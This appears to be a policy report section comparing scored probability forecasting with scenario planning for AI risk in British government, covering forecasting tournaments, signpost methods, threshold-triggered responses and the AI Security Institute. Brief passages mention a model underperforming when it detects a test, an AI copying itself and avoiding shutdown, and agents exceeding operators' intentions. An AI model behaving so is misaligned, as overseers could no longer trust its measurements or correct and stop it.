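GO-Science gives no probabilities for its AI scenarios, so nobody will be able to work out in 2030 whether it was too confident or too cautious. Critics of this approach want governments to ask narrower questions, give a probability for each answer, and score those probabilities later. The best known is Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who spent decades testing the predictions of political experts. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write that scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge them by anything except plausibility, while forecasters believe they can calculate odds.

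### How scoring works

The organisers of a forecasting tournament write questions with a deadline and an outcome that anyone can check. Forecasters give each outcome a probability and can change it as news arrives. The organisers then calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. The original version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.

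Suppose one adviser gives each of ten dangers a 90% chance of occurring, and another gives each of them 60%.

| Forecast for every danger | Score if six of the ten occur | Score if nine of the ten occur |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bold adviser does much better if nine dangers occur, but does worse than someone who answered 50% throughout if only six occur. Forecasters also have no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 by saying 90%.

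Scoring is also fair to units that warn of unlikely dangers. A unit that gives each of ten dangers a 10% chance, and sees one occur, gets a good score of 0.09.

A government can use the scores to learn whose advice to trust, but only after many questions. Suppose one analyst answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and another 60%. The better analyst finishes ahead only about 60% of the time over ten questions, but about 92% of the time over 100. A department could ask 100 short-range questions in a year or two, whereas experts who make 20-year forecasts may retire before those forecasts can be scored.

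### The American tournaments

The best evidence for this approach comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so forecasters could not score well by giving obvious answers.

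The Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. By Tetlock's account, it beat the control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Each year the team named its most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Most of them stayed near the top the following year, which would be very unlikely by luck alone. About an hour of training in probability improved ordinary volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10%.

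The claim that these volunteers beat professional analysts with access to classified information is less certain. Goldstein and colleagues found in 2015 that the project's best method was about 35% more accurate than a prediction market used by intelligence staff. But the project used a more sophisticated formula to combine its volunteers' answers. When volunteers traded on their own market, they did about as well as the analysts.

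The tournament also tested only short-range forecasts. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, and most foresight units look much further ahead.

American agencies have struggled to make probability forecasting part of their routine work. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, reported that the National Intelligence Council would again pilot a crowd forecasting platform after earlier attempts had failed. They wrote that the intelligence services still provided analysis to policymakers much as they had for decades. Good evidence that the forecasts were accurate was apparently not enough to make officials use them.

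### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government has run a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, since April 2020. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which sets standards for government analysts, manages it. In the first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). They could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. Between 30 and 40 questions were open at any time, on subjects such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Arctic sea ice and Covid-19 rates.

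That is only about eight forecasts per person, too few to separate skill from luck for most participants. The rankings mean more for the roughly 200 who took part every month.

There is one public example of the forecasts affecting government work. In October 2020 the organisers asked about Mozambique, and the answers suggested that the risk from jihadists was greater than officials had thought. This led other analysts to look at the country more closely. In March 2021, militants seized the town of Palma, near a large gas project. Nobody has named a decision that resulted from the forecasts.

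Cosmic Bazaar has also covered AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration* has a public leaderboard for joint questions on AI, biofuels and the future of the internet, which closed in January 2024. The government does not appear to have published accuracy figures for Cosmic Bazaar, its internal platform, so outsiders cannot tell whether the platform's forecasts are better than ordinary analysts'.

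### How forecasters did on AI

The most useful test on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began a few months before the release of ChatGPT. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of their 172 questions. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

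| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

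Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by much more. Better language models produced all four outcomes, so the results are more like one large surprise than four separate ones, but that surprise came on the subject where a government most needed a warning.

The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Superforecasters gave a median forecast of $4.50 a kilogram and experts $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

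Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. A government that pays for forecasts should therefore compare them with a simple extrapolation of the current trend, which costs almost nothing to produce.

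Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI's score on the same MATH problems in June 2022. Their central forecast was about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from around the start of 2025, most biology experts and superforecasters thought AI would not match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025.

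In that survey, the typical expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached the virologists' level, but only to 0.4% if strong safeguards were also in place. These figures could be badly wrong, but a health ministry can compare the estimated reduction in risk with the cost of the safeguards.

Critics of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, said that its users' answers to yes-or-no questions about AI were close to chance, citing a Brier score of 0.207. Metaculus replied that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. The score is modestly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. A forecaster who said 70% every time, and was right 70% of the time, would get 0.21.

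Skilled forecasters thus did not reliably protect against surprise on AI. But the size and direction of their errors are on record and can be corrected for in the next tournament.

### What scenario planners say in reply

Scenario planners object that over long periods nobody knows which questions to ask. If British officials had held a forecasting tournament alongside the Cognitive Systems project in 2003, they would probably have asked about household robots and driverless cars. Almost nobody would have thought to ask about the cost of training a language model. Forecasters can also favor subjects that are easy to score, such as test results, and neglect vaguer ones that matter more, such as who will control the technology.

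In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks by 2100. A government could therefore identify its best short-range forecasters and still not know whose long-range forecasts to trust.

Numbers can also give false confidence, as GO-Science argues. A minister told in 2022 that AI had a 2.3% chance of winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025 would have dropped the subject. But a minister told that it was "unlikely" would have done the same, and would have had no way to check the adviser's accuracy later.

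The objections are strong for the 20-year horizons of the Japanese surveys, where experts have a poor record on dates. They are weaker for AI at present, because much can change within a year or two, the period over which scored forecasting works best. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of the research, finds strong evidence that some forecasting tools work but describes much of the literature as immature.

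### Using scenarios to choose the questions

Tetlock and Scoblic propose combining scenario planning with probability forecasting. Planners write scenarios and choose signposts for each one, and forecasters estimate how likely each signpost is. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reported the hope that this would help leaders avoid being caught off guard by rare events while still letting them set priorities.

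*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a paper by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman from the research organisation RAND and Metaculus, turns the idea into five steps. Officials first agree on the subject and the period. They then write scenarios, break each one into drivers and observable signals, and turn the signals into questions, keeping those whose answers would be most informative. They arrange the questions on a map that links each one to its driver. They revise the scenarios as forecasts change and the answers become known. Finally, they brief policymakers, ideally in time for a planning or budget round, and repeat the process.

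Suppose officials start with the rough probabilities in the table for GO-Science's three trajectories. They then estimate how likely AI would be, on each trajectory, to pass a certain test of automated research within a year. All the figures are invented.

| Trajectory | Starting probability | Chance of "yes" on this trajectory | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
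| Slower progress | 30% | 10% | 7% | 46% |
| Continued progress | 50% | 40% | 49% | 51% |
| Rapid acceleration | 20% | 90% | 44% | 3% |

Officials calculate the fourth column by multiplying the second column by the third and dividing each product by their total, 41%. A "yes" more than doubles the probability of rapid acceleration. If "yes" were equally likely on every trajectory, the question would not be worth asking because the answer would leave the probabilities unchanged.

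It is hard to find forecasting questions whose answers would resolve deep disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Officials who disagree as deeply might monitor every signpost for years and still not agree on which scenario was unfolding.

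There is also little evidence yet that the combined method improves decisions. It costs more than either method alone, and officials who never used the scenarios may not use the forecasts either.

### Warning indicators tied to agreed actions

A government can also decide in advance what it will do when a measurement passes a certain level. The Environment Agency works this way on the Thames. Under its 2012 plan for protecting London from the sea, it tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the flood defences, and sets dates for decisions. After a review, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050.

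The OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025) recommends continuous scanning as a trigger for new policy. That works only if officials have already agreed which changes require a response and who must respond.

Suppose British officials decide that hospitals will be in serious danger once a publicly available AI model can complete half of the simulated cyberattacks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Hospitals would need ten months to replace their weakest systems and practise working offline. If the length of attack that AI can manage doubles every five months, ten months is two doublings, so the work must start when AI can manage ten-hour attacks. If it doubles every two and a half months, ten months is four doublings, and the work must start when AI can manage attacks of two and a half hours. With a doubling time of five months, the agreement might look like this.

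| Part of the agreement | What officials decide in advance |
|---|---|
| Measurement | The AI Security Institute tests each leading model on the same simulated attacks |
| Threshold | A model completes half of the ten-hour attacks in two separate rounds of testing |
| Responsible department | The Department of Health and Social Care |
| Response | Within 14 days, the department releases money already set aside and orders hospitals to begin the ten-month programme |
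| Review | Every three months, officials recalculate the threshold from the latest doubling time |

Officials would argue about cost before the emergency, and nobody could later say that another department was responsible for the warning. The agreement would also leave a dated record of whether the government acted, which most foresight work lacks.

The arrangement has weaknesses. A warning might lead the hospitals to spend money on a danger that never arrives, although better computer systems would be useful anyway. Ministers might raise the threshold as AI approached it. A model that detected the test might perform below its ability. Officials can set thresholds only for dangers they have already imagined, so they would still need scanning and scenarios to find others.

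### The AI Security Institute's measurements

The AI Security Institute tests models directly, sometimes before their release, so it can supply the measurements that such an agreement needs. It has also revised its estimates quickly. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, then cut that to under five months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate would make these tasks almost three times as long, and the second would make them more than five times as long. In September, AI minister Narayan told Parliament that the newest models were well ahead of even the five-month trend (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

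Most foresight units take years to learn that they were wrong, but the institute learned of its error within months. However, its tests have a narrower purpose than a scenario. They show what a model can do now, and officials can use the results to project a year or so ahead, but they don't show how companies, workers or other governments will respond.

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter. It warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Foresight reports rarely reach a prime minister's speech so quickly, but Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee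 the next day and called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027.

The letter was probably not the only cause. A cyberattack, apparently assisted by AI, had forced the work and pensions department to take services offline the week before. Burnham had also set up an AI taskforce in July. The institute described itself as "highly uncertain" and gave no probability in the passage Burnham read out, so this warning cannot be scored the way its measurements can.

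### Britain's readiness in late 2026

The institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised the institute's work but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release. The MPs listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government had not defined which risks were acceptable or set thresholds for them, and companies did not have to report serious incidents.

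The government had only recently begun to prepare. In a March 2026 parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) acknowledged that many experts took seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced AI. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute reported cases of AI agents going beyond what their operators intended. In October, the Cabinet Office announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents and how to identify and report near misses (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The government called these measures "first steps". Pilot projects had already used AI to find and fix over 1,000 weaknesses in government computer systems, a more tangible result than most foresight has produced.

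Burnham abolished the science and technology department in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). The new taskforce, which reports to the prime minister, took over the AI Security Institute. This may help the institute's warnings reach the prime minister, but any plan that named the old department would have needed rewriting.

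The largest gap is still in the government's legal powers. Whittaker reported in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Fourteen months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still included the lack of power to restrict or halt a model's deployment in its list of ten gaps. In the hospital example, ministers could order the ten-month programme to begin, but they could not make a company delay its model until the hospitals were ready.
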